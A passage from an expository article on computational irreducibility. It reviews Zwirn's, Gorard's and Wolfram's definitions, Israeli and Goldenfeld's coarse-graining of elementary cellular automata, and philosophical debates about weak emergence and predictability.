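The factorial n! fails in a similar way. It has about n log n digits, so writing out all the factorials up to n! takes about n² log n steps. For n = 1,000,000, the last factorial has 5,565,709 digits and all of them together have about 2.7 trillion. A faster method multiplies the numbers from 1 to n in pairs, then multiplies the products in pairs, and so on, producing almost none of the earlier factorials. With fast multiplication this takes about n log³ n steps, because there are about log n rounds and each takes about n log² n.

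Whether the logistic map, which takes each value x to 4x(1 − x), counts as irreducible depends on how one reads the condition that it has "a limited number of digits". If every value is rounded to a fixed number of digits, there are only finitely many values, so the sequence eventually repeats and a table gives any later term. If only the first value has few digits and the arithmetic is exact, each value usually has twice as many digits as the one before. The last value is then about as long as all the earlier ones together, so listing them all takes little extra time, and comparing speeds cannot distinguish a shortcut from a method that lists every value.

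### Zwirn's revision

Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, changed the definition after the logician Serge Grigorieff found a counterexample. Machines now have a separate output tape on which the head moves only to the right, and they write a marker before each intermediate result. The marker lets the machine built in the proof recognise the data it needs, which the earlier version had assumed it could do. An enumerating machine must now write out every value from scratch, so for 2ⁿ in base 10 it needs at least 0.15n² steps regardless of the digits. This closes the gap in the argument, so neither 2ⁿ nor n! is irreducible under the revised definition.

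Zwirn reaches a similar view without this calculation, by considering the path a computation takes. A machine can compute 3²ⁿ as 3ⁿ × 3ⁿ without passing through most of the powers in between, and it can multiply the factors of n! in any order. His new list of candidates leaves out 2ⁿ and n!.

He also gives the helper program more time. Row n of rule 30 can have 2n + 1 cells, and the average time per step, T(n)/n, is about n. In 2011 the helper had to finish in a time negligible compared with n, which is too short even to write out the row. In the revision, it can take time proportional to the average time per step of the fastest method of any kind. The theorem still holds if running times grow regularly enough.

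Another change concerns processes that are easy to predict only some of the time. Suppose f is irreducible, and let g be a function whose odd-numbered values are those of f and whose even-numbered values are all 1. Half the values of g are trivial, but g still seems irreducible in some sense. Zwirn therefore calls a function f strongly irreducible if, for every n, any computation of f(n) has to pass near all the earlier values, and irreducible if this is true for infinitely many n. The function 2ⁿ meets neither definition, because repeated squaring is fast for every n.

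The revised definition assumes that each function has a fastest program, up to a constant factor. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program, because any program that computes them can be replaced by a much faster one. Zwirn excludes such functions, arguing that they are artificial and that natural problems probably do not behave this way.

Tolerating only a constant factor causes a more serious difficulty. On a computer that can fetch any table entry in one step, the table method for elementary automata is faster than writing out every row by a factor of about log n. If the definition used such computers, the theorem would disqualify the rows of rule 30, the standard example of irreducibility. Zwirn uses Turing machines with several tapes, whose heads have to travel to each table entry, so the saving may disappear. Whether rule 30 could qualify may therefore depend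 on a detail of the computer model unrelated to the rule. A definition closer to Wolfram's intention would tolerate logarithmic factors and require that no method take only n to some power below 2 steps.

Two of the new candidates are counts. In the first, a program decides which words belong to a set, and f(n) is the number of members among the first n words. Zwirn thinks that in general nobody can find this number without testing every word. Some sets do allow a faster method. If the words stand for numbers and the set is the primes, mathematicians can count the members up to n much faster than by testing each number. In the second, f(n) is the number of Game of Life patterns, among the first n or so in some list, that are still alive after n steps. Zwirn offers no proof that either is irreducible, and says that proving this for any candidate is the open problem.

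### Gorard's definition

*A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (Gorard, 2023) starts from a simpler definition. A Turing machine's computation of f(i), for some fixed input i, is reducible if another Turing machine computes f(i) in fewer steps. The difference between the two step counts measures how reducible the computation is.

Taken literally, this definition makes almost every computation reducible, because for a fixed input a machine can print a stored answer. The definition also counts saving a single step as a reduction, and the speed-up theorem allows much larger reductions. Gorard states that any computation by a universal system must be irreducible, but under this definition that cannot be true for a single input.

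The more original part of Gorard's work concerns how step counts combine. He formulates it in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. The objects are the possible states of a machine, including its tape, and an arrow from one state to another is a computation that leads from the first to the second. Suppose that getting from state X to state Y takes at least n steps, and getting from Y to Z takes at least m. The computation from X to Z is irreducible if it cannot take fewer than n + m steps. If it can, the difference measures how reducible it is. For rule 90, finding the value of a cell takes about twenty comparisons in both row 500,000 and row 1,000,000, so doubling the number of rows does not double the number of comparisons.

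Gorard identifies irreducibility with functoriality, using a map that takes states to step numbers and computations to intervals of time. The map is a functor, meaning that it preserves the way computations combine, exactly when the minimum number of steps for a combined computation is always the sum of the minimums for its parts. This gives a compact way to describe partial savings in steps and to compare systems. It does not help to decide whether a particular system is irreducible, because the map depends on those minimums, and finding them is the original problem. In the worked example, a small Turing machine run for four steps, the numbers used appear to be counts of the machine's own moves, which add up for any machine.

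The formulation also extends to computations that branch, in which several rules can apply at once and different branches can arrive at the same state. Gorard calls a branching computation irreducible if one has to trace every branch to find out how they split and merge. This can be true even when each branch is easy to predict on its own. This kind of irreducibility depends on how hard it is to tell whether two states are the same, which for networks means checking whether two differently drawn networks have the same connections. James Boyd's *Multicomputational Irreducibility* (2022) gives a looser definition. It counts a branching computation as irreducible if an idealised machine that works on whole paths faces an undecidable problem, but Boyd says that no known technology can build such a machine.

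### Definitions of 2025 and 2026

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) defines a system as irreducible if, for almost all starting states, every algorithm that predicts the state after t steps takes time at least proportional to t. The phrase "almost all" is useful because it allows for exceptions such as rule 110's all-white row, which has no bearing on how hard other rows are to predict.

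But a bound proportional to t is too weak for cellular automata. Writing out a whole row takes about t steps, so even rule 90 meets the condition, although its shortcut reduces the work from about t² to about t.

The paper also contains a theorem that if some property of a system is undecidable, the system's evolution from some starting state is irreducible. This does not hold in general. A counterexample is a universal computer that makes a move only when an attached clock reaches a power of 2. After a million ticks it has made about twenty moves, so anyone can find its state by working out those moves and setting the clock to a million. This large shortcut exists for every starting state, but whether the computer ever halts is still undecidable, because the slow clock does not change the answer and a shortcut to any given time does not help with a question about all future times.

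Wolfram's most recent approach limits the size of the competing programs. His book proposed testing every Turing machine of a given small size to see which solves a problem fastest. Aaronson doubted that this would work even for machines with five states and two symbols, because comparing them involves knowing which ones halt. The longest known run of such a machine before halting, starting from a blank tape, was then 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that this was the maximum until an online collaboration did so in 2024.

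Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (January 2026) examines all 2,985,984 Turing machines with three states and two colours. Each machine starts with a whole number written in binary on its tape, and if it halts, the tape shows the value of the function. About 1.45 million of the machines appear to halt on every input, and together they compute about 18,000 different functions. About 13,000 of these functions are each computed by only one machine of that size, apart from a trivially equivalent twin. Wolfram regards these functions as irreducible for machines of this size, because no other machine of that size computes them faster. For some of them, the running time grows exponentially with the number of digits in the input.

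Unlike the other definitions, this one has worked-out examples. But a function can count as irreducible under it only because the competing machines are so small. Wolfram reports one function that takes its three-state machine about 2ⁿ steps in the worst case for an input of n digits, and no other machine of that size computes it, apart from the twin. However, the difference between output and input repeats with period 16, so a somewhat larger machine could read the last four binary digits, look up the difference and add it, in a number of steps roughly proportional to n.

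Allowing larger machines does not always speed up a computation much. Wolfram took a function that only one two-state machine computes, in a number of steps that grows like the square of the input length, and found 352 three-state machines that also compute it. Ten were slightly faster, but their running times still grew at least as fast as the square. This is modest evidence that the function is hard to compute, though a much larger program might still do better. A useful definition of irreducibility has to consider programs of every size, so checking a finite list of them cannot prove that a computation is irreducible.

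## Predicting the outline when the detail has no shortcut

These definitions all concern the exact state of a process, which scientists rarely want to know. A forecaster wants tomorrow's temperature, not the position of every air molecule. So a process could be irreducible in its detail and still have a shortcut for predicting the features people want to know.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld argued that physicists need not stop looking for solvable equations and only simulate, a conclusion they thought people might draw from Wolfram's work. That conclusion assumes that predictions must be infinitely precise, but a physical model is usually correct only down to some scale, so its predictions below that scale are of little use. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested the idea on the 256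 elementary cellular automata and reported the full results in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

### Replacing blocks of cells with single cells

Coarse-graining means describing a system by blocks or averages and dropping the fine detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld cut the row into blocks of N neighbouring cells and use a fixed map to turn each block into one new cell. For N = 3, the map assigns a colour to each of the eight possible blocks. Some blocks must share a colour, or the new row would hold as much information as the old one.

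They then look for a rule that the new cells obey. There are two ways to get from a starting row to a later row of new cells. One can run the old rule for N steps and then apply the map, or apply the map first and then run the new rule for one step. The new rule is a coarse version of the old one only if both ways give the same result for every starting row. If A is the old rule, B the new rule and P the map, the condition is

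P(Aᴺ(row)) = B(P(row)).

Influence travels at most one cell per step, so after N steps a block depends only on itself and the blocks on either side. The new rule therefore has the same form as an elementary rule, with each new cell depending on three old ones. Checking the condition takes a finite amount of work, because three neighbouring blocks have only 2³ᴺ possible contents. The attempt fails if the map gives the same colours to two sets of three blocks but different colours to the blocks they lead to. If the condition holds, then for any t, mapping the starting row and running B for t steps gives the same result as running A for Nt steps and then mapping.

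The new row has one Nth as many cells and needs one Nth as many steps, so the work falls by a factor of about N². This is only a constant factor, which doesn't count as a shortcut when judging irreducibility. There is a shortcut only if the new rule has one. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore call a system "compactable" if it has any coarse version, and "predictable" only if the system or one of its coarse versions is reducible.

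### Rule 146 worked by hand

Under rule 146, a cell becomes black when the three old colours are 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes white. The rule belongs to class 3 because its pattern looks random when it starts from a random row. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with one new cell, which was black only if all three were black. They found that the new cells follow rule 128, under which a cell becomes black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

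To check this, suppose three neighbouring cells are black after some step. Their colours depend on five cells from the step before, a, b, c, d and e, so abc, bcd and cde must each be 111, 100 or 001.

- If abc is 100, then bcd starts with 00 and must be 001. Then cde starts with 01, and none of the three allowed triples does.
- If abc is 001, then bcd starts with 01, which is impossible for the same reason.
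- If abc is 111, then bcd starts with 11 and must be 111, and so must cde.

Three neighbouring black cells therefore come only from five black cells one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a block is all black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all black at the start, which is rule 128 applied to blocks.

Rule 128 has a shortcut, because a cell is black after t steps exactly when the 2t + 1 starting cells centred on it were all black. Thirty steps of rule 146 correspond to ten steps of rule 128, so after 30 steps a block is all black only if 63 particular starting cells were. You can check this in the starting row without running rule 146.

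But the coarse picture is rarely interesting. In a random starting row, the chance that 63 given cells are all black is about 1 in 9 × 10¹⁸, so the coarse picture turns white almost immediately and stays white, while the cells underneath go on changing in a complicated way. The coarse picture is informative when the starting row contains long solid stretches of black, because it then shows when each stretch disappears.

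It is also not known whether rule 146 is irreducible. From a single black cell it produces exactly the rule 90 pattern, because the two rules differ only where black cells are adjacent, which never happens in that pattern.

### How many of the 256 rules have a coarse version

There are 2 to the power 2ᴺ ways to assign two colours to the blocks of N cells. Excluding the two maps that give every block the same colour leaves 14 maps for N = 2, 254 for N = 3 and 65,534 for N = 4. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all of these. Blocks of two were enough for about a third of the 256 rules. This surprised them, because only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour automata passes the same test.

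Their second method merges two kinds of block into one colour, then makes any further mergers the condition requires. The resulting rules often have many colours. They found coarse versions for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes, and the new rule never looked more complex than the old one. They found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules obtained from them by swapping left with right or black with white.

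Many of the successes are trivial, and rule 110 is an example. It never produces the block 01010, so that block can appear only in the starting row. If the map makes 01010 black and every other block of five white, then every new cell is white after one coarse step, and the coarse version is rule 0. Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, so this is a universal system with a perfectly predictable coarse version. But the only prediction it gives is that 01010 will not appear. Israeli and Goldenfeld add "however trivial" when they report this result.

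The same trick works, with large enough blocks, for any rule that has at least one block it cannot produce, and 226 of the 256 rules have one. Of the other 30, 14 add up some of the three old cells modulo 2, in some cases swapping black and white afterwards. Rules 90, 105 and 150 are among these 14, and they have shortcuts anyway. The remaining 16 are the ones that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain. Their success with the other 240 is therefore weak evidence that complex rules usually have useful coarse versions.

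The trick fails for rule 30 because rule 30 can produce every block. As in the attack on Wolfram's cipher, a cell's new colour and the two right-hand cells of the three above it determine the left-hand one. One can therefore build a parent row for any block by choosing the row's two rightmost cells freely and filling in the rest from right to left. So rule 30 never reduces to rule 0, however large the blocks.

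### What the universal rules reduced to

Israeli and Goldenfeld also looked for less trivial coarse versions of rule 110. With blocks of six cells, they could merge only two of the 64 blocks, which left a rule with 63 colours. With blocks of twelve, they could remove 1,131 of 4,096 colours, about 28%. These mergers only join blocks whose differences have no effect after N steps, so the new rule is as complex as rule 110.

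The reduction of rule 146 to rule 128 drops a different kind of detail. Replacing one block in the starting row with another that has the same colour under the map can change an ever wider area of rule 146's run, but the coarse picture stays the same. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this detail "relevant", and a complex rule can have a simple coarse version only if the map discards some of it.

They found three other universal automata that reduce to a rule like rule 0, two of them only if the unused entries in their rule tables are filled in suitably. A 14-colour universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik gave a better result. Its table also has unused entries, and if these leave a cell's colour unchanged, blocks of two cells reduce to a four-colour rule under which nothing ever changes. The coarse picture shows where three kinds of permanent structure are, but not the moving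 signals that do the computing.

One can also deliberately build a universal system that has an informative coarse version. Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest giving each cell a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Dropping the letters leaves a coarse version that follows rule 128. This proves that an irreducible system can have a coarse version with some behaviour of its own, but the construction works only because the letters and digits never affect each other.

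Their clearest informative example is rule 184, a simple model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the space ahead is empty. Colouring each pair of cells by whether it holds zero, one or two cars gives a three-colour rule that shows the empty road, the flowing traffic and the jams. However, rule 184 was never a candidate for irreducibility.

### Later searches

Trying every map soon becomes impossible, since there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ two-colour maps for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, assign colours to the blocks one at a time and abandon a partial map as soon as it breaks the condition. This let them search for every reduction of one elementary rule to another, up to blocks of seven, on a laptop. They found 56 new cases, all of them with blocks of five or six:

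| New rule | What it does | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 255 | Makes every cell white, or every cell black, in one step | 32 |
| 204 | Leaves every cell unchanged | 12 |
| 51 | Changes the colour of every cell at every step | 4 |
| 170 or 240 | Moves the whole row one place sideways | 4 |
| 128 or 254 | Shrinks solid stretches of black, or of white | 4 |

So more than half of the new cases are trivial, and only the last four have a coarse picture that does more than repeat or shift.

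The search found no coarse version for 20 rules, the 16 earlier failures plus rules 37, 91, 164 and 218. Israeli and Goldenfeld had already found coarse versions for the last four, presumably with larger blocks. Song and Grochow list as an open question whether the 16 have coarse versions, and note that nobody has a general method for proving that a rule has no coarse version at any block size. *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata* (Magiera and Dzwinel, 2014) had used a different algorithm and found that the proportion of rules with a coarse version rises strongly with block size. We would expect this if missing blocks explain most of the successes, because with longer blocks it is more likely that at least one cannot occur.

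Israeli and Goldenfeld conjectured that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. The rule table for large blocks is enormous, but it follows entirely from the small original table, so it must contain many regularities that a map could use. As a partial test, they checked 10,000 rules for each combination of block size and number of colours. The proportion with at least one missing block approached 100% as the blocks grew, but a missing block guarantees only a reduction to rule 0. They also tried maps that had to divide the colours evenly between black and white. These almost always succeeded when the rule table came from a very short recipe, which suggests that the less trivial reductions may become common too. They could not prove the conjecture, and the 16 elementary rules may be exceptions.

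Jain and Nichele (2023) relax the exact condition in *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA*. They run a rule, count how often each two-cell block occurs, and colour the rare blocks black and the common ones white. They do this for all 88 essentially different elementary rules. In rule 54, for example, the colouring makes the moving diagonal structures easy to see. Because the method requires a finished run and gives no rule for the next row, it helps people see a pattern but not predict it.

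Exact coarse-graining looks harder for quantum systems. *Renormalisation of Quantum Cellular Automata* (2024) studies the simplest case, in which the cells are quantum bits and each block covers two cells and two steps. Most of these automata have no coarse version. The exceptions are those in which information stays in place or moves along unchanged. The paper conjectures that blocks this small offer too few choices of what to discard.

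### The gas example

Physicists were predicting the overall behavior of systems without tracking every part long before anyone studied cellular automata. An office room holds about 10²⁵ molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that each follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet the pressure of a thin gas depends only on the number of molecules, the temperature and the volume. Halving the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure.

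This works because pressure comes from a vast number of impacts on the walls. If n impacts are roughly independent, their random variations mostly cancel, and the total typically differs from its expected value by a fraction of about 1/√n. For 10²⁵ impacts, that is less than one part in a trillion.

A moving gas is closer to Israeli and Goldenfeld's construction. We can divide the room into small boxes that each hold a great many molecules, and keep only the density, average velocity and temperature of each box. The equations of fluid mechanics then serve as the new rule, but they are approximate and fail for some starting states. Suppose a gas has just spread out from one corner of a room. If someone exactly reversed the velocity of every molecule, the gas would go back into the corner, which the fluid equations do not predict. Such starting states are extraordinarily rare, but Israeli and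 Goldenfeld require a rule that holds for all starting states.

In *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) proved that the fluid equations follow from Newton's laws for an idealised gas of hard spheres that bounce off one another, in the limit of ever more and ever smaller spheres. They first derived Boltzmann's equation, which describes how many molecules in each place have each velocity, and then derived the fluid equations from it. Oscar Lanford had derived Boltzmann's equation from Newton's laws in 1975, but his derivation held only for a very short time.

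The fluid equations greatly reduce the number of variables, but they are not always a shortcut. Weather forecasters still have to solve them step by step. In Israeli and Goldenfeld's terms, the air is compactable, and some of its features, such as its pressure when at rest, are also predictable.

### The laws of physics as pockets of reducibility

Wolfram applies the same idea to physics as a whole. He writes in *Can AI Solve Science?* that science is possible only because of pockets of reducibility. Since 2020 his Physics Project has modelled the universe as a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points. The hypergraph changes step by step according to a simple rule, and Wolfram considers these changes irreducible.

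*If the universe is irreducible, how is physics even possible?* describes Stephen Wolfram's conjecture that three of the main theories of physics are large pockets of reducibility: general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity), quantum mechanics, and statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of gases and other bulk matter from that of their particles. An astronomer can use general relativity to predict an orbit without knowing anything about the underlying network in Wolfram's model, just as an engineer can use the gas law without knowing anything about particular molecules. The conjecture depends on this unproven model, except for its claim about gases.

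### Gorard's change of mind

Jonathan Gorard, who helped to develop the Physics Project, used to share this view. According to the podcast page for The Last Theory's *Why I changed my mind about computational irreducibility with Jonathan Gorard* (2023), he now thinks, in the host's words, that general relativity and quantum mechanics "aren't examples of computational reducibility, they're consequences of computational irreducibility". The page lists concepts from Gorard's explanation, mostly from the theory of gases and fluids, including Boltzmann's equation and "molecular chaos".

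Molecular chaos is the assumption that two molecules about to collide have unrelated velocities. Without this assumption, calculating the effect of collisions would require knowing which molecules had met before, and Boltzmann's equation would not follow. In Gorard's view, the fluid laws hold because the detailed motion has no pattern that would upset the averages. Irreducible motion is effectively random to anyone who cannot follow every step, and detail averages out only if it is effectively random.

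Gorard's own derivation of Einstein's equations uses a similar assumption. In *Some Relativistic and Gravitational Properties of the Wolfram Model* (2020), he considers the network that links each updating event to the events that depend on it. In flat n-dimensional space-time, the number of events within t steps of a given event grows like tⁿ, and curvature adds a correction. He assumes that the number of dimensions settles to a fixed value on large scales, which forces the average correction to satisfy Einstein's equations for empty space. The derivation replaces a sum over separate events with an integral, which requires what he calls a "weak ergodicity assumption", roughly that the irregularities average out over a large region. It also assumes that a smooth large-scale limit exists. It shows that any rule meeting these conditions gives Einstein's equations, but does not show that any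 particular rule meets them.

A one-dimensional gas gives some support to Gorard's view. When identical point particles on a line collide without losing energy, they exchange velocities, as if they had passed through each other. This gives an easy shortcut for predicting the whole motion. But the motion is also too orderly for the usual laws to apply, because the set of velocities never changes and so the gas never settles into the spread of velocities that ordinary gases have at a given temperature.

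Other examples suggest that irreducibility is not necessary. When rule 30 or rule 90 starts from a random row, with each cell equally likely to be black or white, about half the cells in any long later row are black, although rule 90 has a shortcut and rule 30 apparently does not. Both rules set a cell's new colour by combining the left cell's old colour p by XOR with something that does not depend on p. Since p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is the new colour, and the same holds in every later row. The randomness that averages out here comes from the starting row. *Computational Complexity as a Source of Thermodynamic Irreversibility* (2005) also argues that a gas of hard spheres does not have to be universal for the laws of heat to emerge from it. This is weaker evidence against Gorard, because a system might be irreducible without being universal.

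A system whose detail is irreducible does not always have a predictable outline. Someone could design a universal automaton in which a signal turns the entire row black if a certain computation ever halts. The average colour of the row would then depend on whether that computation halts, and there is no general shortcut for finding that out.

Wolfram's and Gorard's views conflict less than they seem to. The pressure of a gas is a pocket of reducibility whether or not its shortcut exists because the molecules appear random. Gorard explains why the shortcut exists, and Wolfram's explanation is similar. In *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Wolfram attributes all three theories to the interplay between irreducibility and observers who can do only limited computation.

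The difference in emphasis still affects what we can learn from a law about the detail beneath it. If a coarse law reflects a special regularity in the underlying rule, the law is a clue to that rule. But if it holds because the detail averages out, many different rules should give the same law. Air and water have very different molecules but obey the same fluid equations with different constants, which fits Gorard's explanation better.

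### Questions that a coarse description drops

A coarse description can predict only the features it keeps. The gas law gives the pressure on a wall but not which molecule will hit it next. Rule 128 gives when a solid stretch of black in rule 146 will vanish, but not the colour of any single cell afterwards. If an outcome depends on such details, as when a detector responds to a single molecule, the coarse description does not predict it.

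Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of which features to keep is partly subjective and partly determined by the system, because the rule determines which coarse-graining maps work and people can choose only among those. *Software in the natural world* (2024) gives a more general version of the condition for a map to work, called computational closure. A coarse level is closed if its next state follows from the coarse information alone.

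This limit is especially strict for universal systems. In rule 110, the result of a computation depends on collisions between individual structures, and the coarse versions found so far either keep nearly all of that detail or lose the computation. Knowing that the pattern 01010 never appears gives almost no help in predicting the colour of one cell after a million steps.

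## Whether irreducibility makes a system unpredictable or emergent

Since the 1990s several philosophers have used irreducibility, or something close to it, to explain emergence. A property of a system is emergent if the system's parts produce it but it seems partly independent of them. Common examples are tornadoes, life and the mind. Some accounts attribute this independence to new causal powers that only the whole has. Bedau (1997) called such powers "uncomfortably like magic" in *Weak Emergence* and defined emergence without them.

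Under this definition, a large-scale property is weakly emergent if the only way to derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, including the starting state, is by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step and checking whether the property has appeared. The parts therefore fix a weakly emergent property completely, and it is independent of them only in the sense that no shorter derivation exists. In 2002 Bedau described weakly emergent systems as those that Wolfram calls computationally irreducible.

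### Gliders in the Game of Life

In the Game of Life, a dead cell on a square grid comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. A glider is a group of five living cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. After four million steps, a glider alone on the grid has moved a million cells. We can work this out without a simulation, so the glider's motion is not weakly emergent.

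Bedau considers whether a pattern in the Game of Life will, within a hundred steps, produce a glider that lasts at least twelve steps. An empty grid obviously won't, but for most patterns he sees no way to find out except to run them. Of two random patterns he ran, one was producing a glider by step 26 and the other had produced none by step 115. By running the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern that grows wildly and throws off gliders, people learned that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

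The strongest argument for weak emergence starts with an ideal calculator who knows the rule and the starting pattern exactly and can compute at any speed. Missing data, measurement error and slow thinking therefore cannot explain why she has to work through the steps. If no shorter derivation exists, she has to simulate because of the pattern itself, and no future discovery will change that. The result is still not mysterious, because every cell follows the rule.

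The weak point is the premise that no shorter derivation exists. Bedau knows of no proof of this for the R pentomino or for glider production, and relies on empirical evidence. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* also reports an objection by the philosopher Jessica Wilson that defining weak emergence in terms of derivations makes it about what people can know, not what the system is like. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) adds that whether the ideal calculator must simulate depends on which formal theories she may use. The 1,103 steps are also only a single run, while irreducibility concerns runs of every length.

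A system may be predictable even without a shorter derivation. Bedau notes that most random grids soon produce a glider, and that anyone can run many grids to measure how often. Someone who knows this frequency can predict a glider in the next random grid without simulating it, and will usually be right.

### Emergence as a feature of processes

Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, objects to definitions of emergence that compare wholes with parts, because they make almost everything except mass emergent. He applies the word to processes instead. If a row of alternating black and white cells flips at every step, one can predict its state by checking whether the step number is odd or even. The same blinking pattern can appear at the end of a simulation in which agents imitate their neighbours and settle on local norms. If that simulation has no shortcut, the pattern is emergent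 there but not in the first case. The philosopher Paul Humphreys similarly holds that only a particular occurrence of a pattern can be emergent, so a photograph of the pattern is not emergent.

Huneman uses a theorem by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis to show that the distinction does not depend on human abilities. The theorem concerns a collection of simple machines that all receive the same signal, 0 or 1, at each step. The signal depends on how many machines are in each state. If the rule for the signal treats all states alike, a computer can predict the collection's state at time T in polynomial time. If the rule singles out particular states, the prediction problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. This is better evidence than failed searches for shortcuts, but it assumes that such problems need more than polynomial time.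 It also concerns the hardest cases, so it does not show that any particular run lacks a shortcut.

Processes without shortcuts can also produce random-looking results, which scientists would not normally call emergent. Huneman therefore requires order as well. To detect it, he uses filters developed by James Crutchfield and others, which pick out regular regions of an automaton's pattern and the boundaries moving between them. Such a filter finds no such structure when rule 22 runs from a random start. Humphreys doubts that one definition will cover everything. In *4. Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks* he writes that people use several distinct concepts of emergence, and Bedau's concerns only what one can infer.

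Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, bases emergence on his own formal definition of irreducibility, under which every method of computing a state has to pass close to all the earlier states. In this account, irreducibility is the objective part of emergence and surprise is the subjective part. People are surprised because they can't run thousands of steps in their heads. Beings with greater mental powers would be surprised less often, but they would still have to go through the steps. Zwirn admits that no system has yet been proven irreducible in this sense.

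One of his illustrations, Langton's ant, shows that a system can behave surprisingly and still have a shortcut. The ant starts on a grid of white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward. Its path looks random for about 10,000 steps, after which it falls into a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line. From that point, division by 104 gives its position after a trillion steps, although hardly anyone would have expected the result. For the all-white grid, the run itself proves that the straight line continues, because the ant keeps entering untouched squares and meets the same conditions in every cycle. Zwirn calls the straight line an observation that nobody can prove, but the unproved claim is that the ant does this from every finite starting pattern.

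### Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection

These accounts all assume that the outcome of an irreducible system can be predicted only by simulating it. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only when the prediction must cover all cases at once, extend over infinite time, or be perfectly precise and certain. The paper examines three readings of irreducibility.

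On the first reading, irreducibility is a form of the halting problem. The halting problem rules out a single algorithm that is right about every program, but not separate algorithms that are each right about a large class of programs. This objection is correct, but it attacks a weak reading. Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks this reading is the closest to Wolfram's, but Wolfram's claim is about how many steps it takes to reach a given state, and that question is always decidable.

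The second reading uses running times, as Zwirn does. Suppose every bacterium in a colony divides once per generation. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, while doubling the total each generation takes about n steps. But growth rates ignore constant factors, and a wasteful version of the doubling method is slower than one-at-a-time addition until n reaches 10. A lower bound on growth holds for every n above some finite threshold, which may be small, so Tabatabaei Ghomi goes too far in concluding that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only as time goes to infinity. The definition does not give the threshold, though, so a forecaster cannot use it to judge a run of a particular length.

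On the third reading, predicting the outcome is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. For 100 towns, Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate of 10⁶² centuries for a computer made of all the atoms in the universe, but points out that people quickly find good approximate answers to such problems. The estimate applies to trying every route. Better programs have found the exact shortest tour through 85,900 points, so NP-hardness does not rule out even exact answers in particular cases. But if travel costs can be arbitrary, guaranteeing a route within any fixed factor of the cheapest is also NP-hard.

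The last part of the technical argument relies on coarse-graining. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's reduction of rule 110 to rule 0, and infers that irreducibility disappears in any coarse-grained view. This is the weakest step, because that reduction predicts almost nothing and their searches found no coarse version of rule 30.

### Degrees of success

More generally, prediction comes in degrees. Tabatabaei Ghomi distinguishes accuracy, precision, certainty, how far ahead a forecast reaches, and how wide a range of cases it covers. For example, if the temperature turns out to be 14°C, a forecast of 14.5°C is more accurate than one of 16°C. No scientific forecast is perfect in any of these respects, yet people call eclipses predictable.

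The Brier score, which meteorologists use, measures both the accuracy and the certainty of forecasts. For each possible outcome, the calculation starts with the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the result. Adding the squares for each day and averaging over the days gives 0 for a perfect forecaster and 2 for one who is always certain and always wrong. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two forecasters who each get six out of ten rainy days right. The one who claims 60% confidence scores 0.48, and the one who claims 90% scores 0.66.

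A third forecaster who knew nothing and said 50% every day would score 0.5. The cautious forecaster barely beats this, and the overconfident one does worse. A graded view of prediction therefore needs a baseline, and with one, irreducibility may matter more than Tabatabaei Ghomi allows. The colour of rule 30's centre cell after n steps has no approximate value, and the two colours are about equally common. Nobody knows a method that predicts the colour noticeably better than 50% of the time with much less computation than running the rule. If someone proved that no such method exists, the cell would be unpredictable even by this modest standard. Cryptographers use a related condition for random-number generators, which are secure if nobody who sees the earlier output, but not the key, can guess the next digit noticeably better than chance in a reasonable time.

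Tabatabaei Ghomi poses a dilemma for philosophers who define emergence by irreducibility. If a system is emergent whenever nobody can predict it perfectly without running it, every natural system is emergent and the word is useless. If imperfect predictions also count, irreducibility no longer guarantees that prediction fails. The first half of the dilemma holds for physical systems, which nobody can measure exactly. It does not hold for cellular automata, since one can perfectly predict rule 90 or a lone glider in the Game of Life without running them, but apparently not rule 30. Bedau also defines emergence by derivation from exact rules and conditions, so measurement error does not make a pendulum emergent. But most people interested in emergence want to know about brains and societies, where the second half of the dilemma is a serious problem.

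One response is to treat emergence as a matter of degree. Paul Hovda proposed measuring it by the amount of simulation a derivation needs, but conceded that the amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes from this that the measure is partly arbitrary. Comparing growth rates makes it less arbitrary, because they depend much less on such choices.

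### Later replies

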